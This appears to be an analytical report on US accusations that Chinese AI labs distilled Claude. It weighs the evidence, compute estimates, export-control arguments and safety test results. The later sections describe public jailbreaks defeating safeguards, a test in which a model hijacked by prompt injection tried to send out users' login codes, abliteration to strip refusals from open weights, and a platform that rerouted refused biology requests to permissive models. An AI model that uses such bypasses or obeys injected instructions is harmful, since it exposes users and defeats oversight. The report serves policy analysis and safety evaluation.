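The finding that officials encouraged distillation fits the agencies' judgement that Beijing probably knew, and the two support each other because they come from different material. But officials can promote distillation as a way to build cheaper models without having American models in mind, and those who do have them in mind may not know about fraudulent accounts. Encouragement is also much weaker than an order, though it would undermine any suggestion that companies were acting against their government's wishes.

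Anthropic's central claim is that named companies used Claude to train their models. The Reuters review makes this more plausible because it gives outsiders good reason to think that companies like these distil American models when they can. The review doesn't make Anthropic's count of 151 million exchanges more plausible. Some of the traffic went through other companies' cloud platforms, and those companies could confirm part of the count from their own records.

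### How the accused have replied

The accused companies have said very little. None of the six named in the September advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. AP had also received no immediate answer from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Zhipu when it published *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). In June, Alibaba did not respond to Global Times, a newspaper that then defended the company. After Anthropic's own September report, Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond.

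DeepSeek did answer an earlier distillation accusation, from OpenAI. In 2025 its researchers published a paper on R1 in Nature and told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though they accepted that its underlying model had been trained on web pages containing AI-written text. Javaheri and colleagues describe this as a rebuttal, after which the allegations resurfaced. The rebuttal covers only R1 and OpenAI, not what DeepSeek did with Claude in July 2026. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders have to take its word, as they do Anthropic's.

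Silence counts slightly against an accused company, because an innocent developer that was sure of its facts could easily deny the accusation, even if it would find it hard to prove that it had never trained on Claude's outputs. But a company may also stay silent because its lawyers told it not to comment, or because it doesn't know what its contractors and employees have been doing.

The Chinese government has responded much more openly. In April Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the White House's accusations "groundless" and a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. After the September advisory, the commerce ministry said the claims had no legal basis. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.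 Another foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to its own strength in science and technology.

The ministry calls the accusations groundless but also argues that distillation is normal, which would not matter if they were. The second argument reads more like a justification than a denial, and it doesn't address the fake accounts, which are a large part of the American complaint. In July the ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. That may well be true, but Chinese developers publish many of their models as open-weight, often under licences that allow distillation, whereas Anthropic's terms do not.

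Chinese commentators have mostly questioned American motives. Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Global Times that Washington was forcing a link between companies' technical work and the Chinese state to justify further sanctions. That is a fair challenge to the agencies' claim about government awareness, because they published no direct evidence for it. In June, Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, said of the Alibaba letter that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data sources and better algorithms. Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of Claude conversations. Neither man offered evidence about what the accused companies had done.

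The Chinese regulator's reported investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot is more informative than any of these statements. While Chinese spokespeople were accusing Anthropic of distorting the facts, the regulator apparently thought that Anthropic's account of customers' requests reaching Claude might be true. Officials would have had little reason to question the two companies if they were sure that Anthropic had made it up. But the report depends on unnamed sources, and an investigation does not show that the account is true.

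## How much of Chinese AI progress comes from distillation?

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude and said that their apparently rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". It did not say how large that part was. Klein told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not precisely quantify them. In September Anthropic wrote that its own research had found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected, but it published no figures for that research.

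The cleanest test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, once with Claude's outputs and once without. Only the developers could do that, and publishing the result would mean admitting to the distillation. Everyone else has to rely on indirect evidence, starting with how much text the campaigns collected.

### How much text the campaigns collected

Anthropic counts exchanges, but developers measure training data in tokens. The examples DeepSeek used to distil its own R1 model were about 5,000 tokens long. If the exchanges were the same length, the 150,000 that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would contain 0.75 billion tokens, and the 151 million attributed to Alibaba would contain 755 billion. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens for pretraining V3, the first stage of the model's training, according to its December 2024 technical report.

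| Body of text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude, February disclosure | 0.75 billion |
| Examples DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models | About 4 billion |
| Fine-tuning examples for Olmo 3, an American open model | 20 billion |
| DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude, 14 days in July | About 60 billion |
| Alibaba's exchanges with Claude, May to July | About 755 billion |
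| Pretraining data for DeepSeek V3 | 14.8 trillion |

By this estimate Alibaba's exchanges come to about 5% of V3's pretraining data, and DeepSeek's February exchanges to 0.005%.

The assumed length could be too low or too high. Nathan Lambert, who helped build Olmo 3, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects post he wrote on the day of Anthropic's February announcement. At those lengths, Alibaba's exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 10 to 26% of V3's pretraining data. But programming tools usually resend the whole conversation with each step, so the total for a long session counts the same text many times. Some of Alibaba's exchanges were also engineering work that may have produced no training data.

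Developers mostly use distilled data after pretraining, when datasets are far smaller, so later training is a better comparison. Lambert's team used 20 billion tokens for Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning, and he thought ten times as much would be reasonable. On that basis he dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to "meaningfully improve" a model's later training. He still did not consider distillation crucial to what Chinese models can do.

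His verdict on DeepSeek is now out of date. If Anthropic's September count is right, DeepSeek collected a dataset about three times the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set in two weeks of July. Zhipu's campaign was smaller, but Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges that passed through Zhipu's system for cleaning reasoning traces in ten days of June. If each one produced a usable trace, Zhipu gained about as many examples as the 800,000 that DeepSeek used to distil R1.

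### What a student gains from a few examples

In 2024, the Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers in the Reuters review trained an Alibaba model on 10,750 examples. Their paper reports that it outscored o1-preview, OpenAI's early release of o1, on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. AIME has only 30 questions a year, and the Alibaba model was already good at mathematics, so the result is weak evidence that the model improved more broadly.

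In 2025 Muennighoff and colleagues needed even fewer examples. For *s1* they chose 1,000 questions, collected answers and reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models, and used them to fine-tune an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 8 questions out of 30 to 15. When they trained it on their full pool of 59,000 examples, it got 16. (Google's model still displayed its reasoning at the time. Lambert suspects that fear of distillation is why Google soon hid it.)

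A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics. Alibaba's model must have learned most of what it needed in earlier training, and the examples taught it to work through a problem at length before answering. That explains why a tiny amount of the right text can help so much, and why 59 times as many examples added so little. A developer that has collected millions of exchanges is probably well past the point where more examples of the same kind help. The value of the additional exchanges depends on whether they cover new skills.

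DeepSeek ran a larger experiment when it distilled R1, training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 of R1's examples. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, an American research institute that tracks AI progress, compares the results by size. On AIME, R1 scored 79.8%, and the students with 32 billion, 7 billion and 1.5 billion weights scored 72.6%, 55.5% and 28.9%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and the same students scored 62.1%, 49.1% and 33.8%. The essay says the students had access to R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on R1's written output, which a rival could do with a model it reaches through an API. DeepSeek did have R1's complete reasoning traces, however, and such traces are hard for a rival to get from Claude.

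The R1 paper also reports a comparison directly relevant to Anthropic's claim. DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-weight Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples from R1, for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled version. For a model of that size, distillation from a stronger model took less compute and worked better than reinforcement learning alone.

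### From test scores to computing power

Epoch AI tried to estimate from results like these how much computing power distillation saves. The savings matter because Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Judging by the R1 students' results, distillation appears to be equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute several times on GPQA, and a hundred times or more on MATH, an easier test that covers mathematics.

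This difference between the two tests suggests that the saving depends heavily on what a developer measures. The essay therefore considers models that kept up across a broad range of tests. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of the recipe, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from larger ones, are plausibly several times smaller than their teachers and only slightly worse on many tests. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5-mini's only about 56% of the time. The mini models fall further behind on questions that require factual recall.

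The author's "weak guess" is that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold but does not close it. He calls the evidence patchy, and one of his measures is in tokens and another in model size, neither of which converts neatly into computing power. His estimate is still the most useful one available, and an effect of that size would make Anthropic's phrase "in significant part" fair.

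### Why some researchers expect a smaller effect

The sceptics mainly argue that distillation is a poor substitute for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Another model's attempts are less useful because the model being trained would not have made them itself. Lambert points out that generating attempts is most of the cost of reinforcement learning, and that the developer has to do it on its own chips. He expects distillation to account for less of the final result as developers use more reinforcement learning. In a later post, *How distillation is used today*, he argues that this has already begun.

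Distillation can help at the start of training. If a model fails every attempt at a task, there are no successes to reinforce, and a set of good examples gives it something to learn from. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, accepts that distilled data is excellent for this but denies that it is necessary. A developer can instead have its model try each problem many times and train on the successes, though this takes more computing power. DeepSeek turned a pretrained model into a reasoning model using only reinforcement learning, and the result worked, though its behaviour was somewhat odd. This doesn't quite prove that DeepSeek did without other models' outputs, since it has acknowledged that the underlying model's pretraining data included web pages with AI-written text.

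According to the Zyphra researcher, the hard part of reinforcement learning is building a wide variety of practice tasks, scoring attempts reliably, and stopping the model from cheating. Developers have to solve these problems themselves, and a stock of Claude's answers does not help much. But Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its practice tasks, and that Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests. If so, Claude's programming work also contributed to the part that the sceptics consider most important.

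The two sides therefore disagree partly about what to count. Lambert and the Zyphra researcher mostly ask how much a model gains by imitating Claude's answers. Anthropic's phrase "capabilities extracted from American models" is broad enough to include everything Claude did for a Chinese developer. A Chinese lab would probably miss Claude's help with programming if it lost it, but so would any software company, and few people would call that help distillation.

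Lambert also doubts that grading by a strong model adds much. He says graders are erratic and a model like Fable is too expensive to use that way at scale. He thinks distillation is most valuable in subjects new to a lab. His example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American models are far ahead. A lab could collect some physics problems, have a frontier model answer them, and use the answers as a first training set. It would then still need a long programme of filtering and reinforcement learning.

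Even then, according to Lambert, a smaller, less obvious model often works better as a teacher than the strongest models, which the leading open projects have struggled to use. He adds that Fable 5 probably came too late to help train Kimi K3. That conflicts with the American agencies' September advisory, which said that Moonshot had extracted data from Fable 5 to help train it. Neither side has published enough to settle the disagreement.

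Kevin Xu, who visited most of China's leading AI labs in 2026, thinks distillation mainly makes up for a shortage of good data. American labs pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, Xu reports that China has no comparable industry, and that one team he met had tried local suppliers and found their data too poor to use. The Zyphra researcher likewise says that Chinese labs distil American labs, which themselves distil people.

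Xu expected the independent labs to depend on distillation most, because companies like Alibaba and Xiaomi can draw on data from their other businesses, but he acknowledged that the big companies might also be distilling without having been caught. About two weeks later, the Alibaba letter became public. Alibaba's count is now the highest on Anthropic's list, which suggests that having data from other businesses does not remove the incentive to distill Claude.

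Xu and the Zyphra researcher both believe that China could build its own data industry, and that losing access to American models would not stop its labs for long. Xu calls it a temporary setback. But Chinese models trail American ones by only months, so even a six-month setback could double the gap, which would matter a great deal to people who think the next two years are critical.

### Comparing the Chinese developers

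If distillation were the main source of progress, the developers that did the most of it should tend to have the best models. Anthropic's February disclosure attributed about 23 times as many exchanges to Moonshot as to DeepSeek. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released that January, scores 148.2, and DeepSeek's V3.2, from the previous December, scores 146.5. Zhipu's GLM-5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus, both from February, score 146.6 and 146.1, and Anthropic had accused neither company at that point. The margins of error are several points wide, so the four models are practically level.

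That comparison weakens the case for a simple link between the number of exchanges and model quality, but Anthropic counts only the exchanges it detects on its own service. DeepSeek may have relied on other teacher models, and the American agencies say that Alibaba was already distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025. The developers also differ in chips, staff and the size of their models.

Anthropic said that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning traces to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Plus on 16 February and Qwen 3.6 Plus at the end of March, so none of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic counted from May to July could have gone into either release. The traces came from Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only 11 days before Qwen 3.5 Plus came out. Anthropic may have meant later updates to those Qwen models, or earlier exchanges that it left out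 of the count. Either way, the 151 million exchanges, the largest number in the dispute, do very little to explain how Alibaba's models got as good as they were in the spring.

Stan (2026), citing The Information, reports in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* that Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, forbade researchers to distil rival models years before the United States threatened sanctions over the practice. Anthropic has never accused ByteDance of distillation. If the ban held, a Chinese company can build strong models without distilling American ones.

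But Zhang reportedly accepted that the ban would slow progress, and several smaller rivals that Anthropic did accuse have since overtaken ByteDance. Epoch AI also guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro model makes inefficient use of the computing power that went into it, as one would expect from a developer that had given up distillation. It makes the same guess about xAI's Grok models, though, so the inefficiency could have another cause. Outsiders also can't tell whether ByteDance's researchers obeyed the ban. On balance, the evidence slightly favours Anthropic, since it suggests that abstaining from distillation slowed ByteDance down.

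Chinese labs have also made discoveries that distillation can't explain, because a developer would not find them by collecting a rival's answers. In 2024, DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs by compressing its record of the text it has read, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt against the model's other attempts at the same problem. Epoch AI's author admires this work but points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models and the first reasoning models. He also notes that American labs can adopt whatever Chinese labs publish, so these discoveries do less to close the gap than their quality might suggest.

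Zhipu released GLM-5.1 in April. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, tested it on ten hacking exercises based on flaws his own team had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. GLM-5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, the model it was allegedly distilled from. The flaws were not public, so GLM-5.1 could not have memorised the answers. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better than both.

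Lebovic was replying to the White House memo, which said that distilled models appear comparable only on select benchmarks. He shows that this is not always true, but ten exercises in one field are a small sample, and Claude's safeguards against hacking may have lowered its score. On Epoch AI's broader index, Opus 4.6 leads GLM-5.1 by 155.3 to 149.9.

A distilled model can become more capable than its teacher, because its developer can keep only the best answers, combine several teachers and continue training with reinforcement learning. Xu says this can never happen, but Anthropic's own products are a counterexample if Lambert is right that an earlier Claude Sonnet overtook the larger Claude Opus partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. So if Zhipu did distil Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1's results would mean that Zhipu had added something of its own.

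### Does a steady lag show copying?

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported on 29 May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI puts the difference at 8 points on its index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier version of the measurement found a gap of three months and 7 points. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so people often treat this as the gap between China and the United States.

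If a Chinese developer could only copy, its models would trail by a steady lag, equal to the time it takes to collect a new American model's answers, train on them and release the result. MiniMax would have started this process almost immediately, since it allegedly turned to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

Other causes would produce the same pattern. Developers learn a lot just from seeing that something works. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less computing power. Researchers also spread knowledge by changing jobs and publishing papers. Epoch AI's author thinks the simplest explanation is that the gap in computing power has also stayed about the same. A four-month lag is therefore consistent with a great deal of distillation or very little.

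The lag may not be steady. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measures it on 17 tests by recording when a closed model first reached each score and how long an open one took to match it. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private tests, where developers can't train on the questions. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The results for Chinese models alone were similar.

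If that is right, the gap widened while Anthropic was reporting ever larger distillation campaigns. That counts against the idea that distillation is rapidly closing the gap, though the gap might have grown faster without it. The difference between public and private tests partly supports the White House's complaint that distilled models look better on popular tests than they are, but any developer can train towards a popular test without distilling anything. The post also warns that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests in particular.

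The answer also depends on which American model one compares against. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched a score that GPT-5.4 had set only 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 on the same index, against 51 for the other two.

Computing power is more informative than the lag, because it shows how much there is to explain. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Its figure for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as many. GPT-5 came out less than six months earlier and scores 150 on the index, only 2 points more than Kimi. Some of that efficiency is ordinary progress. If better methods cut the cost of a given level of performance by three quarters a year, as Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, then 173 days would account for a factor of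 about 1.9:

$$4^{173/365} \approx 1.9, \qquad \frac{11.4}{1.9} \approx 6$$

That leaves a factor of about six. Distillation could explain most of it, since Epoch AI's "several times" is in the same range. But the factor of six also includes Moonshot's own research, ideas it learned from others, any training towards the tests, and the error in a speculative estimate of GPT-5, so it is closer to an upper limit on distillation's contribution than a measurement of it.

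### What distillation implies for the chip controls

When Chinese models do well, opponents of export controls say the controls have failed because Chinese engineers have learned to manage without the best chips. Anthropic replied in February that people draw this conclusion only because they cannot see the distillation. It argued that the progress came partly from American models and that, because distilling at scale takes advanced chips, distillation campaigns "reinforce the rationale for export controls". A critic could agree that distillation contributed to the progress but argue that restricting chips does not achieve much if Chinese labs can get the benefit of American chips by buying answers from American models.

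Both arguments assume that distillation contributes a lot. They disagree about whether a Chinese developer still needs large numbers of chips after distilling.

Anthropic's claim that extraction itself requires advanced chips is the weakest part of its case. When a Chinese lab sends Claude a request, the chips that produce the answer belong to Anthropic or a cloud company. The lab needs its own chips to train on what it collects, but not very many. Training once on Alibaba's 755 billion tokens would take about 5% as much computing as pretraining a model of the same size on V3's 14.8 trillion, and less if Alibaba discarded the poorer answers. A chip shortage severe enough to prevent this training would also have kept Alibaba from building the model.

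Chips matter much more for everything else. A developer needs them to pretrain the student model, run experiments on how to train it, generate its attempts during reinforcement learning, and serve customers. Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some customers' requests to Claude is consistent with this, because a company with spare chips would have had less reason to do that. Klein's milder statement to Fox News, that advanced chips still "very much matter", is easier to defend than the announcement.

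Anthropic's argument works only if distillation helps enough to explain Chinese progress but not so much that chips stop being scarce. Suppose American labs have ten times as much computing power as a Chinese rival, and distillation makes the rival's computing power go $d$ times as far. The remaining gap is $10/d$. If $d$ is close to 1, as the Zyphra researcher's argument suggests, distillation can't explain why Chinese models do so well, and Anthropic can't use it to answer opponents of the controls. If $d$ is 10, the gap disappears, and the controls achieve nothing as long as the rival can reach American models. Epoch AI's guess of 3 is in between, and would leave the rival facing a gap of more than threefold.

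If distillation multiplies whatever computing power a lab has, tighter controls still hurt. When the original gap grows from tenfold to twentyfold, the remaining gap for a lab with $d=3$ also doubles. The critics' argument is stronger if distillation lifts any student to a fixed distance behind its teacher, however few chips the student's developer has. The R1 experiment suggests that distillation doesn't do this. All the students learned from the same teacher, but their AIME scores fell from 72.6% to 28.9% as they got smaller, and larger models take more computing power to train and run. The MATH scores fell much less, from 94.3% to 83.9%, so the critics may be right about easier tasks.

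One can also reject Anthropic's account of Chinese progress and still support chip controls. Lambert does not think distillation is crucial, but he describes it as a way for labs with money but no chips to get more computing power, and much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips. He considers distillation almost impossible to stop, and concludes that restricting chip sales would have far more effect than trying to police access to models.

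The gap between American and Chinese AI has widened since early 2025, which does not fit well with the assumption behind the dispute, that Chinese progress makes the export controls look like a failure. Tang Jie, whom Epoch AI identifies as Zhipu's chief executive, has said the gap may be growing, though the head of a company short of chips has reasons to say so. Epoch AI says the data centres American companies are building, with millions of chips, could widen the gap in computing power in the near term, though Chinese labs might get more computing power by smuggling or renting chips. If the gap in computing power widens and Chinese models fall further behind while distillation continues, that would be better evidence that chips were what mattered than any count of exchanges.

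## Are distilled models more dangerous?

Anthropic argues that distillation threatens national security as well as its own business. It says a student model learns its teacher's abilities but not its safeguards. The student's developer may then publish the weights, or China's military may use the model. Either way, people whom Anthropic would have refused or banned could get help with hacking or weapons from a model almost as capable as Claude. Some steps of this argument have much better evidence than others.

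### Do dangerous abilities transfer?

In its September report, Anthropic said its research had found that a distilled model can help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking "even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects". It said this is because general reasoning ability drives a model's performance on nearly every task. By this account, a distilled model that learned to reason from exchanges about software would also get better at planning a laboratory experiment. If so, Anthropic can't solve the problem by refusing dangerous questions, because a distiller doesn't need to ask any.

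Anthropic did not name a study or publish results to support the statement. To check it, an outsider would need to know which student model Anthropic trained, on how many exchanges, and how much its score rose on a test of dangerous biology. They would also need the result for the same student trained on a weaker teacher's answers, because extra training of any kind might have produced the gain.

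Research on harmless subjects makes the claim plausible. The 1,000 examples in the s1 experiment improved an Alibaba model's mathematics mostly by teaching it to use knowledge it already had. The same could happen in biology if the student model learned the facts during pretraining, and the best Chinese models have a lot of scientific knowledge. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8.

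But distillation passes on facts less well than reasoning, as the poor factual recall of OpenAI's "mini" models suggests. A distilled model can't reason its way to an obscure laboratory detail that appeared neither in its pretraining data nor in the answers collected from the original model. Anthropic's claim is therefore easier to believe about hacking, where a model can test its code by running it, than about biological weapons.

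The evidence from GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next model, doesn't settle the question. Zhipu allegedly collected an American model's solutions to hacking exercises on purpose, so GLM-5.3's hacking skill doesn't show that such abilities emerge from unrelated exchanges. GLM-5.3 also didn't simply inherit the skill from Claude Opus 4.6, which Zhipu allegedly used mostly for grading. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that on 100 of Anthropic's own test tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% and Opus 4.6 in none.

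### Why the safeguards stay behind

Claude's filters, called classifiers, are separate programs that check traffic and block dangerous exchanges. A distiller receives only Claude's text, so the student model can't inherit the classifiers. It could learn Claude's trained refusals, because those are text, but distillers usually remove them before training since they want a student that completes tasks.

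A Just Security article arguing for sanctions reports that academic and industry research suggests distillation can weaken a model's safety training. The article says safeguards "do not necessarily transfer", while Anthropic says they do not. The weaker wording is more accurate, because a developer can choose to distil restrictions too. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did this in one area by asking Claude for inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions. American developers also distil their own large models into smaller ones and sell them with safeguards. A distilled model therefore has few protections until its developer adds some, and the important question is whether Chinese developers do.

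### Tests of Chinese models' safeguards

Anthropic first complained about a Chinese model's safeguards a year before it accused anyone of distilling Claude. In his February 2025 interview with Schneider, Amodei said that DeepSeek's R1 had done worse than any other model Anthropic had tested at withholding hard-to-find information about biological weapons, and had no blocks against sharing it. He did not think the model was truly dangerous yet, and he gave no scores. A month later, Anthropic told the White House that R1 had answered most of the company's questions about biological weapons, even when they were plainly malicious.

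CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested three DeepSeek models that September. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*, it used public jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The DeepSeek models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other restricted subjects in 95 to 100% of tests, compared with 5 to 12% for the American models. CAISI also tried to hijack models working as agents by planting malicious instructions in their tasks. DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out users' two-factor login codes in 37% of those tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

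GLM-5.2 did better in July 2026. CAISI gave it 30 hacking requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, first directly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused most of them both times, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a piece of software with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test.

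The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a similar result from SaferAI, a non-profit. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks or the biology tasks that could serve good or bad ends. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

Claude's safeguards also hinder honest users, because security engineers need to build attacks to test their own systems. CAISI's comparison slightly favors the American models. CAISI accessed them as a paying customer would, with the classifiers switched on, but it ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. Zhipu's hosted service may block more. The test fairly measured what someone who downloads GLM-5.2 can get from it, but part of the gap comes from how Zhipu distributes the model rather than from how it trained the model.

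For Moonshot's Kimi K3, the published results concern hacking ability. In a joint test with Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI gave it 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4%. CAISI awards partial credit for each stage of an attack, and K3 did not reach the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it on an average of 20, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article took this as a sign that alarm about open models may exceed the threat.

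GLM-5.3 came out the following month and weakened that reassurance. In Anthropic's test on the same 41 flaws, it built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

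These figures come from a competitor. Irregular, a security research company, tested GLM-5.3 separately and reported that it refused none of the offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. The American government's testers called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems.

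*Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, as released, refuses harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models do. Anthropic objects that these refusals are easy to get around.

### When anyone can download the model

Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its refusals permanently. One method, called abliteration, finds the internal activity associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it. Anthropic's researchers did this to GLM-5.3, and Kumari reports that the altered model refused much less but still performed most of its normal tasks. CAISI tested only what people could achieve through prompts and called its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

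Claude's own safeguards often fail too. The Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked about 30 organisations in 2025 used Claude Code to do so. In its September report, Anthropic described a suspected Russian espionage group that used Claude at almost every stage of its operations, including automatically altering its malware until security products stopped detecting it. Both groups would have found a model without safeguards more convenient, but Claude was good enough for their purposes.

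The clearer difference is that Anthropic could afterwards read what the groups had asked for, ban their accounts, warn the authorities and improve its filters. Nobody can do any of this when a hacker runs a downloaded model on rented servers. The attacks are also getting cheap. Anthropic had a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combine two publicly known flaws into an attack on Chrome. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of computation by the model, and cost $20.40.

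Open weights also help defenders, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. A small company that can't get into Anthropic's programme for trusted security teams can use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in its own software. But it still has to fix them and get the fixes to every user, while an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw.

Some users already look for models that refuse less. Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers, many of them virologists, covert access to Claude. When Claude refused a sensitive request, the platform sent the request to a competitor's model. The platform's developer later wrote a test that failed if a forbidden biology prompt reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Anthropic did not name the other models or say that they were distilled, so this case shows demand for permissive models, whether distilled or not.

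### What evidence is there of military use?

The best evidence that the Chinese military uses models from the accused companies is its own purchasing records. Just Security cites the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, which documented dozens of People's Liberation Army (PLA) contracts for systems built on DeepSeek models. It also cites Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which analyzed nearly 3,000 AI-related PLA contracts and found that Chinese policy creates regular routes for commercial technology to reach the armed forces.

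American officials have also accused DeepSeek of willingly supporting China's military and intelligence operations, and said it will probably continue to. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its trade blacklist for advancing China's military modernisation.

The purchasing records are good evidence because the PLA produced them for its own purposes. They show that it wants this technology, but not how well the systems work. None of the evidence Just Security cites connects a military system to an ability that came from an American model. The PLA can also download DeepSeek's open models without the company's help, just as it could download an American open-weight model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. So for the military use of open models, a company's loyalty to Beijing matters less than its decision to publish them.

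Anthropic's own example is the Kimi user, probably affiliated with the PLA, who asked the Chinese chatbot for help with surveillance data. But Moonshot had forwarded the request to Claude, so the case involves Claude itself rather than a model distilled from it. Anthropic did not say how Claude answered.

### Would the danger exist without distillation?

The main objection to Anthropic's argument is that a developer can publish a dangerous model without distilling anything. Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 specifically on hacking tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that critics doubt anyone can enforce such safeguards once the weights are public. If Zhipu had made the same choices without ever sending a request to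 Claude, the released model would pose the same kind of danger.

The test results support this objection. The agencies' September advisory accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu of distilling many of the same American models, but Chinese models differ considerably in how readily they answer dangerous biology questions. Distillation alone doesn't explain that variation, which probably reflects how much safety training each developer did. CAISI's 2025 evaluation included gpt-oss, an American model whose weights are also public. TechRepublic's figures for the American group suggest that an open-weight model can at least resist public jailbreaks, though anyone can still remove its refusals.

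Anthropic's concerns about GLM-5.3 also fit the objection. According to Kumari, Anthropic worries about who can obtain and modify the model, which would apply equally to a model trained entirely on Chinese data.

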